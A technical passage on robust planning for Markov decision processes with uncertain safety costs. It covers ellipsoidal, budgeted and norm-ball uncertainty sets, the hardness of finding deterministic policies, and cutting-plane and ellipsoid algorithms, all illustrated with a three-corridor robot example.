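Suppose the error e can be any vector of Euclidean length at most ρ, so that U is a ball around the nominal cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e · x is at most the length of e times the length of x, with equality when the two vectors point in the same direction. The margin is therefore ρ‖x‖₂, where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of x. Dividing visits evenly among n state-action pairs, instead of always using the same pair, reduces the margin from ρ to ρ/√n.

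An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball. If e = Mu for a fixed matrix M and any vector u of length at most 1, then e · x = u · (Mᵀx), and the robust constraint becomes

> Σ ĉ(s, a) x(s, a) + ‖Mᵀx‖₂ ≤ d

This is a second-order cone constraint, which bounds the length of a vector by a linear expression. Standard solvers handle it reliably, though the problem is no longer a linear program.

Ellipsoids have a statistical interpretation. If the designer's beliefs about the cost function follow a normal distribution with mean ĉ and covariance matrix V, the total cost of a plan x has standard deviation √(xᵀVx), and an ellipsoid with MMᵀ = κ²V produces a margin of κ standard deviations. With κ = 1.645, the true cost of any plan that satisfies the robust constraint has at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit.

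The ellipsoid itself can be much less likely to contain the true cost function. For three corridors with κ = 1.645, the probability is about 56%. The plan is still safe in most of the remaining cases, because it exceeds the limit only if the errors raise the costs of the corridors it uses. A designer who wants the ellipsoid to contain the true cost function with 95% probability needs κ = 2.8, which makes the margin 70% larger.

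### Budgeted sets

In a budgeted set, at most k costs differ from their nominal values, each by at most δ(s, a). The worst-case margin for a given plan is the sum of the k largest values of δ(s, a) x(s, a) across all pairs. The robust constraint is the nominal one when k = 0 and the constraint for the box when k equals the number of pairs.

The set is not convex. With k = 1, corridor 1 may cost 0.1 more or corridor 2 may cost 0.1 more, but halfway between these two functions both corridors cost 0.05 more, which exceeds the budget of one deviation. Since convex hulls do no harm, the designer can allow partial deviations: each pair deviates by a fraction of δ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to at most k. The result is a polytope, and its dual gives the constraints

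> Σ ĉ(s, a) x(s, a) + kλ + Σ μ(s, a) ≤ d
>
> λ + μ(s, a) ≥ δ(s, a) x(s, a) for every pair, with λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0

The unknown λ acts as a threshold, and μ(s, a) covers any part of δ(s, a) x(s, a) above it. The program adds only λ and one μ(s, a) for each state-action pair. Listing every possible combination of deviations as a separate scenario would be impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pairs out of 100.

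### The corridors with a deviation of 0.1

The table compares the uncertainty sets for the corridor robot, with a limit of 0.4 and a deviation of 0.1. "Total deviation" means the absolute errors add up to at most 0.1. The set of building-work scenarios and the budgeted set with k = 1 have the same margin, so they have the same best plan.

| Uncertainty set | Margin | Best plan | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
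| None (nominal cost only) | 0 | (0.333, 0.667, 0) | 7.33 |
| Total deviation | 0.1 · max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 6.5 |
| Euclidean ball | 0.1 · ‖x‖₂ | (0.255, 0.545, 0.2) | 6.22 |
| Box | 0.1 | (0, 1, 0) | 6 |

We can trace the differences by starting with a robot that always takes corridor 2. Its nominal cost is 0.3 and its margin is 0.1 under all three sets, so it exactly reaches the limit and earns 6. It gains 4 for each trip it switches from corridor 2 to corridor 1 and loses 4 for each trip it switches to corridor 3.

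Under the box, moving a trip to corridor 1 raises the cost by 0.3, and moving one to corridor 3 lowers it by 0.2. To keep the cost from rising, the robot would have to move three trips to corridor 3 for every two it moves to corridor 1. That would lose reward, so it stays in corridor 2.

With a limit on the total deviation, each trip that leaves corridor 2 also reduces the margin by 0.1, as long as corridor 2 remains the busiest. Moving a trip to corridor 1 now adds only 0.2 to the worst-case cost, and moving one to corridor 3 reduces it by 0.3. The robot can therefore gain reward by moving three trips to corridor 1 for every two it moves to corridor 3. It continues until corridors 1 and 2 each carry 37.5% of trips and corridor 3 carries the remaining 25%. The nominal cost is then 0.3625 and the margin 0.0375. Sending more trips through corridor 1 would make it the busiest and increase the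 margin.

Under the Euclidean ball, the margin at first falls by the same 0.1 per trip, then more slowly as the robot spreads its trips. The robot therefore gains less from spreading them, and its reward rises only to 6.22.

Larger budgets quickly remove the advantage. If two corridors can deviate at once, the margin is 0.1 times the combined share of the two busiest corridors, and the best possible reward falls to 6, the same as with the box.

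### Assumptions about correlated errors

A box does not restrict how the errors combine, so it allows all of them to be as bad as possible at the same time. Suppose the designer knows that each of the three costs can exceed its estimate by at most 0.1. At the upper corner of the box, every cost is 0.1 above its estimate, and no uncertainty set consistent with this knowledge can contain a higher value for any cost. The box is therefore the most cautious choice, since no such set can give any plan a higher worst-case cost.

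This caution is sometimes justified. If the designer counted near-collisions with one type of sensor that misses some of them in every corridor, all three costs could be 0.1 too low at once. An uncertainty set that contains only such shared errors is a line segment, far smaller than the box, but it gives the same margin of 0.1 for every plan because spreading trips across corridors does not reduce the effect of a shared error.

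The set with a limited total deviation assumes that large errors do not coincide. One cost may be 0.1 too low, but if all three are too low by the same amount, each can be off by at most 0.033. The Euclidean ball raises that limit to 0.058, so it suits moderate errors that arise separately. A stretched ellipsoid can represent positive or negative correlations between the errors.

The robot can earn more when the errors offset one another. Suppose the designer knows the total foot traffic but not exactly how it divides among the corridors, so the estimate may assign up to 0.1 of the cost to the wrong corridor. The margin is then 0.1 times the difference between the largest and smallest entries of x. The best plan is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which earns 6.8. A box with the same range for each corridor would again allow only 6.

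Comparing the sets at equal radius also favors the ball, because a ball of radius 0.1 excludes almost half of the box, including all its corners. To contain the whole box, the ball needs a radius of 0.1 · √3, or about 0.173, and the best plan then earns only 5.49. A designer whose only evidence is separate ranges should therefore use the box. The smaller sets allow more reward, but using them is justified only if the designer has evidence of how the errors are linked.

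### Norm balls as a penalty on concentrated visits

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derived the margin for a whole family of balls. They studied the worst-case objective, in which the agent maximises its lowest possible return, and they measured the error in the reward by the norm ‖e‖ₚ = (Σ |e(s, a)|ᵖ)^(1/p). If this norm can be at most α, the worst-case return is

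> nominal return − α‖x‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For a safety cost, the same term becomes a margin added to the nominal cost. When p = 2, the uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball. When p = 1, the set limits the total deviation, and q is infinite, so the norm of x is its largest entry. As p grows without limit, the ball approaches a box with equal ranges, and the norm of x approaches the sum of its entries. Gadot and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1.

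In machine learning, regularisation means adding a penalty to the objective to steer the optimiser away from certain solutions. Here the penalty falls on policies that concentrate their visits on few state-action pairs, because the worst-case reward function lowers the reward of each pair by α(x(s, a)/‖x‖_q)^(q−1), which for p = 2 is proportional to how often the policy visits the pair. For the best plan under the Euclidean ball in the corridor example, the corresponding cost function raises the costs of the three corridors by about 0.040, 0.086 and 0.032.

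An equal-sided box subtracts the same constant from every policy's return in the worst case, so an agent that maximises its worst-case return behaves as it would without uncertainty. Under a safety limit, however, that constant uses up part of the allowance, and the corridor robot has to change its plan.

Gadot and colleagues compare these coupled sets, which have one radius for the whole reward function, with rectangular ones. If each state has its own ball of radius α, the penalty is the average of α‖π(· | s)‖_q over states, weighted by visit frequency. This penalty favours policies that vary their actions within each state but ignores how visits are spread across states. For example, with Euclidean balls, a policy that visits 100 states equally often and always picks the same action in each has a penalty of α under the rectangular set and α/10 under the coupled set.

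Part of this difference comes from size alone, since 100 separate errors of length α combine into an error of length 10α. A coupled ball with that larger radius would also give this policy a penalty of α.

The coupled sets need a different algorithm because robust dynamic programming, which minimises over the rewards separately in each state, can return a policy that is much too cautious. Gadot and colleagues prove that it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the coupled one. Their method computes the policy's visit frequencies, derives the worst-case reward from them, evaluates the policy under that reward and takes a gradient step. They prove that, for finite p greater than 1, the shortfall from the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. This is much faster than the later guarantee by Kitamura and colleagues for general cost sets,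 because the norm penalty is smooth for these values of p. For p = 1, the proof does not apply because the penalty has kinks wherever two pairs tie for the most visits.

In the first of two experiments testing the approach, Gadot and colleagues generated a small random decision process with a known nominal reward. They trained one policy with a separate Euclidean ball of radius α for each state (a rectangular set) and another with a single ball of radius α for the whole reward function. They then tested both policies on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a normal distribution with correlated errors, which the agent did not know about, and averaged the worst 5% of returns. Across a range of α values, the single ball produced better worst-case returns and was less sensitive to the choice of α. The rectangular set is much larger at the same α, so comparing the policies across the whole range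 is more informative than comparing them at any one value.

The second experiment used two simulated control tasks, a car that has to climb a hill and a four-legged robot that has to walk. Gadot and colleagues added a stretch where the agent is penalised, and they kept its extent fixed in training but varied it in testing. Over 10 training runs per method, their algorithm outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when the stretch differed greatly from the one in training. It also outperformed domain randomisation, which trains on many varied rewards and so had information that their method lacked. Their algorithm also beat PPO under the unchanged reward, so some of its advantage may come from the general benefits of regularisation rather than from robustness. Neither experiment imposed a safety limit, so the results support the regularisation penalty as a training method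 but do not show that it keeps a cost below a threshold.

### When the policy must be deterministic

The best corridor plans under the ball and the total-deviation set both randomise. If the robot must always take the same corridor, its occupancy measure has a single entry of 1, so every set in the table adds the full margin of 0.1. The robot then takes corridor 2 and earns 6 with any of them. In larger problems, the dynamics spread even a deterministic policy's visits over many states, so the shape of the set still matters, but the best deterministic policy becomes much harder to find.

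*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies this problem for processes with a fixed number of steps and rewards only at the end, assuming that at most k end states have a lower reward than expected. The model goes back to Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu, who named it "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" and showed that a planner can efficiently compute the best randomised policy for any k.

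A deterministic policy can still be preferable. Wu and colleagues mention that pedestrians find it harder to predict a car that randomises its actions, and that safety certification may require reproducible behaviour. In other problems, an action represents a choice that cannot change between visits to a state, such as the layout of a factory.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if the process has only two steps and only one reward can deviate. The proof uses the problem of dividing 3n numbers into n groups with equal sums. The agent first arrives at random in one of 3n states, each with a probability proportional to one of the numbers. In each state it chooses one of n end states, which all have a reward of 1, but one of these rewards may drop to 0. The worst-case expected reward is therefore 1 minus the probability of reaching the most likely end state. A deterministic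 policy achieves the best possible value, 1 − 1/n, only if its choices divide the numbers into groups with equal sums. A randomised policy achieves it by choosing each end state with equal probability.

The same construction applies to a safety limit. Let every end state have a nominal cost of 0, let any one of these costs rise to 1, and set the limit at 1/n. A robustly safe deterministic policy then exists only if the numbers can be divided equally, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the policy to be deterministic. The average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic, so the occupancy measures no longer form a convex set. The uncertainty set is as easy to handle as before, since the designer can still find a given policy's worst case by adding up the k largest losses.

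With more steps and a larger budget, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case reward unless P = NP. Wu and colleagues show this with a network in which the agent starts at one of several points and has to reach a different end state from each. If two routes cross, a deterministic policy without memory must act the same way on both after the crossing, so it reaches the same end state from both starting points. An agent that remembers where it started can keep the routes apart, and its worst-case reward can be larger by an arbitrary factor. Memory did not help when the agent could randomise, but it helps here because the agent can use its random starting point as a source of randomness.

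For the case with two steps and one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. The algorithm runs two routines and keeps the better result.

One routine guesses which end state will lose its reward and how large the loss will be. It maximizes the reward collected elsewhere while keeping at least the guessed amount at that end state, which the agent still receives if a different end state fails. Up to a small error, this guarantees a worst-case reward of at least the smaller of R and L. The other routine limits how much reward may depend on any single end state. It solves a linear program and rounds the solution to a deterministic policy, which guarantees about (R + L)/2 − 2L. The better of the two guarantees is always at least about R/5, because the first reaches that level when L is at least R/5 and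 the second exceeds it when L is smaller.

In practice, the algorithm did far better than this. Wu and colleagues tested it on 93 problems, including machine-maintenance problems, instances built from their hardness proof, and random instances in which a single deviation does great damage. It always achieved at least 91% of the best worst-case reward. It took less than 15 seconds on each instance from the proof, whereas the commercial solver Gurobi, which searches for the exact optimum, reached a 15-minute limit on six of the eight with 45 intermediate states.

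Uncertain transitions make the deterministic problem even harder. If two transitions can deviate, it is NP-hard to decide whether any memoryless deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero. Unless P = NP, this means no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the optimum.

A guarantee that a policy achieves some fraction of the best reward also does little to show that it meets a safety limit. Suppose the safety reward is the probability of avoiding a collision, and the best deterministic policy achieves 99% in the worst case. A policy with 91% of that value avoids a collision about 90% of the time, so its collision risk is about 10% instead of 1%. A designer who needs a deterministic policy can use the approximation to find a candidate, but must then compute the candidate's worst-case cost and compare it with the limit.

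## The cutting-plane algorithm step by step

A cutting-plane algorithm begins with one cost function and adds another only when the current plan breaks the limit under that function, whereas dual reformulation puts the whole uncertainty set into the planning problem before the solver starts. For the cutting-plane algorithm, the designer needs only a routine that finds the worst-case cost function for a given plan, not a formula for the support function.

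Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe such an algorithm for convex problems with uncertain data. They say the ideas behind it are not new. When the constraints are linear in the unknowns, as they are for occupancy measures, the algorithm reduces to Kelley's classic cutting-plane method.

### The loop

The algorithm alternates between two subproblems. The master problem is the planning problem with the limit imposed only for a finite list C of cost functions, so it is an ordinary linear program. The worst-case oracle takes the master problem's solution x and returns a cost function in U under which x has the highest cost.

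```
input:  nominal cost ĉ (a member of U), limit d, tolerance η ≥ 0
C ← {ĉ}
repeat
    x  ← solution of the master problem:
            maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)
            subject to Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d for every c in C,
                       the flow equations, and x ≥ 0
    c* ← a function c in U that maximises Σ c(s,a) x(s,a)
    v  ← Σ c*(s,a) x(s,a) − d
    if v ≤ η: return x
    add c* to C
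```

The violation v is the amount by which the plan's worst-case cost exceeds the limit. The cut is the new row Σ c*(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d.

For the sets described so far, the oracle only has to find the error that produces the margin, which takes a short calculation. If the absolute errors add up to at most ρ, the oracle adds ρ to the cost of the most visited state-action pair. For a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, it returns ĉ + ρx/‖x‖₂. For a general polytope, it solves a linear program in c.

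When many cost functions tie for the worst, the oracle's choice among them affects how quickly the algorithm finishes. In the corridor robot example with a box of half-width 0.1, the nominal plan never uses corridor 3, so any cost between 0 and 0.2 for that corridor gives the same worst case. If the oracle returns 0.2, the cut is 0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃ ≤ 0.4, and the next candidate is the robust optimum. If it returns 0, the cut gives corridor 3 zero cost, so the next candidate sends 43% of trips through it and the loop needs at least one more cut. Entries of x are never negative, so a higher cost always makes a tighter cut, and the oracle should break ties by choosing the highest cost.

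A problem with several safety limits has one oracle for each limit. Mutapcic and Boyd add a cut for every limit that the candidate violates, and note that the oracles can run in parallel. If the task reward is also uncertain, the master problem maximises the auxiliary variable t, and another oracle returns the reward function under which x earns the least.

### Why the cuts are valid

A robustly safe policy meets the limit d under every function in U, including every c*, so no cut excludes it. Each cut does exclude the current candidate, because the candidate's cost under c* is d + v, which is more than d.

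Cuts never remove a robustly safe policy, so the master problem's feasible region always contains all such policies. The problem's optimal value, the master value, is therefore an upper bound on the reward of the best robustly safe policy. Adding a cut can only shrink the region, so this bound never rises. If the master problem has no feasible solution, no policy is robustly safe.

These two facts also show why the loop can stop when the violation is zero or less. The candidate is then robustly safe, and no robustly safe policy can earn more, so it is optimal.

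Any function in U that puts the candidate x over the limit gives a valid cut, so c* does not have to be the worst function for x. The worst function matters when deciding whether to stop.

### A run on the corridors

Suppose again that the absolute errors in the three corridor costs add up to at most 0.1. The limit is 0.4 and the nominal costs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Step | Candidate | Master value | Worst-case costs | Cost of the candidate |
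|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 7.33 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.467 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 6.8 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| 3 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 6.5 | either of the above | 0.4 |

The first master problem contains only the nominal cost, so it returns the nominal plan. That plan uses corridor 2 most, and the oracle adds the whole error of 0.1 there. The resulting cut is

> 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≤ 0.4

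The same inequality applied when only the cost of corridor 2 was uncertain, so the second candidate is the plan from that example, which avoids corridor 2. It sends 60% of trips through corridor 1, about whose possible errors the master problem has no information yet. The oracle moves the error to corridor 1 and returns a second cut:

> 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≤ 0.4

The third candidate satisfies both cuts with equality. Subtracting one cut from the other gives x₁ = x₂. Substituting x₃ = 1 − 2x₁ into either cut gives 0.8x₁ + 0.1 = 0.4, so x₁ = 0.375. Corridors 1 and 2 tie for the most trips, and adding the error to either corridor's cost gives a total cost of exactly 0.4. The violation is zero, so the loop returns this plan, which is the same one found in the previous section by weighing the margin against the nominal cost. The uncertainty set has six vertices, one for raising and one for lowering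 each cost, and the algorithm used two of them.

The first two candidates are unsafe, with worst-case costs 17% and 15% over the limit. The second earns much less than the first but is barely safer. In every run, the loop continues only if the violation is above the tolerance η, so every plan before the last one breaks the limit by more than η. If a designer stops the program early and deploys the latest plan, that plan will be unsafe.

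The candidates also change sharply from one iteration to the next. Corridor 2's share of trips falls from two thirds to zero, then rises to more than a third. Mutapcic and Boyd reduce such jumps by penalising the squared distance between the new candidate and the previous one, which greatly reduced the number of iterations in their tests. But a plan computed with the penalty no longer maximises the reward over the master region, so its reward is not an upper bound.

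### When the loop stops

For a polytope, the loop can run with zero tolerance, provided the oracle always returns a vertex. It can do so because a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex. If the candidate x breaks the limit under a vertex c*, then c* is not yet in C, because the master problem requires x to meet the limit under every function in C. Each vertex therefore enters C at most once, so a polytope with N vertices allows at most N cuts.

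N can be enormous. A budgeted set with ten deviations among 100 pairs has trillions of vertices, so the theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops but gives no useful bound on how long it takes. According to *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015), Bienstock and Özbay were the first to use this kind of vertex argument for constraints containing sums of maxima. Their 2008 method added only some of the vertices and worked well for setting stock levels under budgeted uncertainty, but its performance on other problems was unknown.

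A set with a curved boundary has infinitely many extreme points, so the loop may never reach a violation of zero. With a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, the master values for the corridor robot are 7.33, 6.41, 6.32 and 6.28. They approach the optimum of 6.22 but never reach it, because finitely many flat cuts cannot reproduce a curved boundary. The violations at these steps are 0.075, 0.046, 0.011 and 0.004, so a tolerance of 0.005 would end the run at the fourth step.

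The algorithm is guaranteed to terminate if the tolerance is positive and U is closed and bounded. The proof below is Mutapcic and Boyd's, applied to occupancy measures.

1. Let x_k be the candidate at step k and c_k the function that the oracle returns for it. If the loop does not stop at step k, then Σ c_k x_k > d + η.
2. Every later candidate x_j has to satisfy the cut from step k, so Σ c_k x_j ≤ d.
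3. Subtracting gives Σ c_k (x_k − x_j) > η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most G times the distance between x_k and x_j, where G is the greatest Euclidean length of any function in U.
4. Any two candidates are therefore more than η/G apart. Occupancy measures lie in a bounded region, which has room for only finitely many points that far from one another.

A volume argument turns step 4 into a number. Draw a ball of diameter η/G around each candidate. The balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a slightly enlarged ball around the region. If the region has dimension n and lies in a ball of radius R, the number of steps that end without stopping is at most

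> (2RG/η + 1)ⁿ

Mutapcic and Boyd give this bound without the 2. In their proof, they use balls of diameter η/G but compute the volume as if η/G were the radius.

For the corridor robot, whose plans form a two-dimensional triangle, a tolerance of 0.001 gives a bound of about 1.6 million steps, but the run above took only three. The bound grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, so in larger problems it only guarantees that the algorithm eventually stops. Mutapcic and Boyd report that about ten steps usually suffice for a good approximate solution. In one of their tests, the design of an array of 40 antennas whose positions are slightly uncertain, the algorithm stopped after 20 steps and had a very good design after ten.

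### Repairing an unsafe candidate

A designer who has a baseline policy, one already known to be safe, can turn any candidate into a safe plan. The repair comes from Mutapcic and Boyd. Let the candidate x have violation v, so that its worst-case cost is σ(x) = d + v. Let the baseline z have slack s > 0, so that σ(z) = d − s. Because σ is convex, a plan that gives the baseline a share θ satisfies

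> σ((1 − θ)x + θz) ≤ (1 − θ)(d + v) + θ(d − s) = d + v − θ(v + s)

The right-hand side equals d when θ = v/(v + s). That share of the baseline is always enough.

For the corridor robot, always taking corridor 3 has a worst-case cost of 0.2, which leaves a slack of 0.2. The first candidate violates the constraint by 0.0667, so the corridor 3 policy needs a share of 0.0667/(0.0667 + 0.2), or 25%. The resulting mixture, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), earns 6.0 and has a worst-case cost of 0.375.

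The repaired plan's reward is a lower bound on the best robustly safe reward. After one step, the optimum is known to lie between 6.0 and 7.33, and after two steps, between 6.0 and 6.8. The lower bound stays at 6.0 because the second repaired plan earns only 5.69, so the designer keeps the first. Master values never rise, so the latest one is always the tightest upper bound. Repaired rewards can fall from one step to the next, so the designer should store the best repaired plan found so far.

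The share v/(v + s) is often larger than necessary because it is calculated as if the same cost function were worst for both plans. Here the candidate's worst case raises the cost of corridor 2 and the baseline's raises the cost of corridor 3, so the mixture stays below the limit. A designer can call the oracle at several values of θ and keep the smallest safe one. For the first candidate, the smallest safe θ is 2/11, or about 18%, and the reward rises to 6.36. The extra calls are worth making because always taking corridor 2 is also robustly safe and already earns 6.

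A baseline with less slack is sometimes the better one to mix in. A robot that divides its trips evenly between corridors 2 and 3 has a slack of only 0.15, so the formula requires a share of 31%. But this baseline earns 4 instead of 2, and the repaired plan earns 6.31 without any search over θ.

If the robot carries out the mixture by picking one plan at random at the start and keeping it for its whole working life, it has a 75% chance of following the unsafe candidate, and the limit holds only on average over that choice. The designer can instead compute the stationary policy that corresponds to the averaged occupancy measure. This policy has the same expected cost, but it makes a new random choice of action at each visit to a state.

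The repair also helps in choosing the tolerance. If the nominal plan earns B more reward than the baseline, repairing a candidate with violation v lowers its reward by at most Bv/s. With corridor 3 as the baseline, B is 5.33 and s is 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.00375 ensures that the final repaired plan is within 0.1 of the optimum.

Another way to remove the last small violation is to impose the limit d − η in the master problem and stop when a candidate's worst-case cost is at most d. The termination proof still works, because each rejected candidate violates its new cut by more than η. The master values are now upper bounds for the tightened problem, so they can fall slightly below the original problem's optimum. In the corridor example with η = 0.001, even meeting the tightened limit in full lowers the best reward only from 6.5 to 6.485.

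### Oracles that miss the worst case

Finding the worst case is easy for linear costs and the sets above. It becomes difficult when the cost depends on an uncertain quantity in a complicated way, as the underwater drone's energy use may. The oracle may then have to use local search or random sampling, which can miss the worst case.

The oracle doesn't have to return the worst member of U, as long as it still finds violations. Its cuts are still valid and the master values are still upper bounds, though the loop may take more steps. Mutapcic and Boyd tested an oracle with a relative accuracy of only 10% on a random problem with 50 unknowns and 100 uncertain constraints. It converged more slowly than an exact oracle but added fewer constraints, because it missed some violations at each step.

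If the oracle finds no violation where one exists, the loop stops and returns an unsafe plan. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot tests only for errors in corridor 2. After the first cut, this test finds nothing wrong with (0.6, 0, 0.4), and the loop returns it as safe, although its true worst-case cost is 0.46. The gap in the test led the optimiser to this plan, because the master problem favours routes whose possible errors no cut yet covers. An oracle's accuracy on typical plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the plan that the loop returns.

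A known error bound restores the guarantee. If the oracle always comes within ε of the highest cost, the final plan's true worst-case cost is at most d + η + ε, and the designer can lower the limit in the master problem by η + ε to keep that cost within d. In the antenna problem, Mutapcic and Boyd search over 36 directions and prove that this search has an error of at most 0.76%. They concede that without such a bound, nobody can be sure that even a single given plan is safe. They advise making the oracle's search most thorough when the loop is about to stop.

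If the oracle maximises over a larger, simpler set that contains U, the final plan is safe, but some cuts may come from functions outside U and exclude safe policies. The master values then bound the best reward only for the larger set.

Rounding in the linear-programming solver causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. If η is smaller than that amount, the oracle can return a vertex that is already in the list, and the loop can repeat the same step forever. The tolerance η should therefore be larger than the solver's tolerance.

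### Cuts or dual reformulation

Cutting planes and dual reformulation find the same optimum when the oracle is exact, so a designer can choose between them on speed and convenience. For a robot with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the planning problem has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 flow equations. With a budgeted uncertainty set, dual reformulation adds 10,001 unknowns and 10,000 inequalities. Twenty cuts add only 20 inequalities and no unknowns, but the designer has to solve the master problem 21 times.

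Each master problem differs from the last by only a row or two, so the solver can start from the previous solution and solve the next one faster. In a test by Mutapcic and Boyd, 20 steps of one variant took 622 iterations of Newton's method when each step started from scratch and 124 when it started from the previous solution. Solving the nominal problem, which ignores the uncertainty, took 32, so the faster robust run needed about four times as much computation, excluding the oracle's. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) notes that full solutions at every step can still be prohibitive for large problems, and replaces them with gradient-type updates that take little computation.

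The number of cuts depends on the uncertainty set and the best plan. If the set limits total deviation, each useful cut raises the cost of a single state-action pair. If hundreds of pairs tie for the most visits under the best plan, the loop may need a cut for each, and reformulation looks better.

Published comparisons disagree on whether reformulation or cutting planes are faster. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) tested both on budgeted uncertainty and found cuts up to a hundred times faster on linear programs, but not on problems with whole-number unknowns. Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2015), in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*, found no clearly dominant method. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) summarises their results for ellipsoidal sets as the reverse of Fischetti and Monaci's, with reformulation faster on linear programs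 and cuts faster on problems with whole-number unknowns.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that reformulating an ellipsoidal constraint produces a cone constraint, which modern solvers handle well on its own but less well alongside integer variables. Cuts keep every constraint linear. Reformulating with a budgeted set also gives a linear problem, so it avoids this disadvantage.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest running both methods in parallel and stopping when either finishes. They found that this can reduce the running time to 50–75% of what either method takes alone, though it uses more processors.

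*ROmodel* (2021), a software package for robust optimisation, offers both reformulation and cutting planes. On a set of case studies with 30 instances each, the median time was 74 milliseconds for reformulation and 330 milliseconds for cutting planes. But in one case, which involved choosing where to build facilities under uncertain demand with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, the cutting-plane solver reached the optimum within ten minutes and reformulation did not. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* describes a similar result for the pooling problem, which involves blending materials from several sources. Cutting planes performed better there because reformulation made an already non-convex problem more complex.

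None of these tests involved a Markov decision process. A planning problem with randomised policies is a linear program, so the closest evidence favours cuts for budgeted sets and reformulation for ellipsoids. Deterministic policies require integer variables, for which the evidence favours reformulation for budgeted sets and cuts for ellipsoids. The tests support both rules only weakly, because flow equations give planning problems a structure that the test problems lacked. Reformulation is not available when the designer has an oracle but no convenient description of U.

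### Cuts for uncertain rewards

Researchers have used the master-oracle loop for uncertain rewards since well before the recent work on safety limits. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses it to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Each generated constraint contains a reward function r and an occupancy measure g that competes with the current plan f under that function. It requires the regret bound δ to satisfy

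> δ ≥ Σ r(s, a) g(s, a) − Σ r(s, a) f(s, a)

The master problem minimises δ over f and is close to a standard planning program. In the experiments, the loop converged quickly with relatively few constraints. The oracle problem is harder to solve than it is for a safety limit, because r and g are both variables and their product appears in the constraint. For a safety limit, the only variable is the cost function and the objective is linear.

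An algorithm by Zhang and colleagues is the closest match to the loop for safety limits. It generates cost constraints in the same way, up to a tolerance, while also estimating the transition probabilities. Other constrained planners use cuts for a different purpose. For example, *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) applies Vaidya's cutting-plane method to the weights on a fixed list of known costs.

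Work from 2025 and 2026 develops the same tools mainly outside planning. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) studies decisions in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all outcomes. The number of constraints in its reformulation grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. To avoid listing them all, the paper uses algorithms whose upper and lower bounds converge to the optimum, and tests them on inventory and investment problems. *Mean Robust Optimization* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty sets from clusters of data points and gives both a convex reformulation and a cutting-plane procedure. Its speedups of several orders of magnitude come from the clustering, which shrinks the problem, so these results do not show how fast cuts would be for a robot with an uncertain safety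 cost.

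## Ellipsoid, dual and double-oracle methods

The basic loop usually stops after a few cuts, but the guaranteed bound on the number of cuts grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, and an unlucky run can need almost that many. Suppose a robot has one state and 100 actions, all with the same task reward and nominal cost. The uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, and the cost limit allows a margin of 0.9ρ/√10 (about 0.285ρ) above the nominal cost. A plan that divides its visits evenly among ten actions needs a margin of ρ/√10 (about 0.316ρ), so it is unsafe. The worst-case oracle returns a cost function that adds 0.316ρ to the cost of each of those ten actions. Any other such plan shares at most nine of them, so this function adds at most 0.285ρ to its cost and the cut does not exclude it. Because all plans earn the same reward, the master problem can return all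 17 trillion of these plans one after another.

A solver is very unlikely to do this badly in practice. Still, a safe plan was easy to find, since an even split among all 100 actions has a margin of only 0.1ρ. The loop can miss it because its candidates lie at the edge of the region left by the cuts, where a cut may remove little more than the candidate itself. A cut through the middle of the region always removes a large part of it.

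### The ellipsoid method

The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the best plan and always queries its centre. It needs a separation oracle, a routine that either confirms that a point lies in a convex set or returns a hyperplane separating the point from the set. For the set of robustly safe plans, the worst-case oracle provides most of this routine, because the cut it returns for an unsafe plan is such a hyperplane. Before running the method, the designer uses the flow equations to eliminate one unknown per state, which leaves n unknowns, where n is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states.

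An ellipsoid with centre z is the set of points x with (x − z)ᵀP⁻¹(x − z) ≤ 1, where the matrix P determines its shape.

1. Query the centre z.
2. If z is unsafe, let g be the cost function from the worst-case oracle. If z has a negative entry, choose g so that g · x ≤ g · z keeps the plans where that entry is larger. If z is a safe plan, record it and let g = −r, because any better plan earns at least as much reward as z.
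3. The best plan lies in the half of the ellipsoid where g · x ≤ g · z. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains this half:

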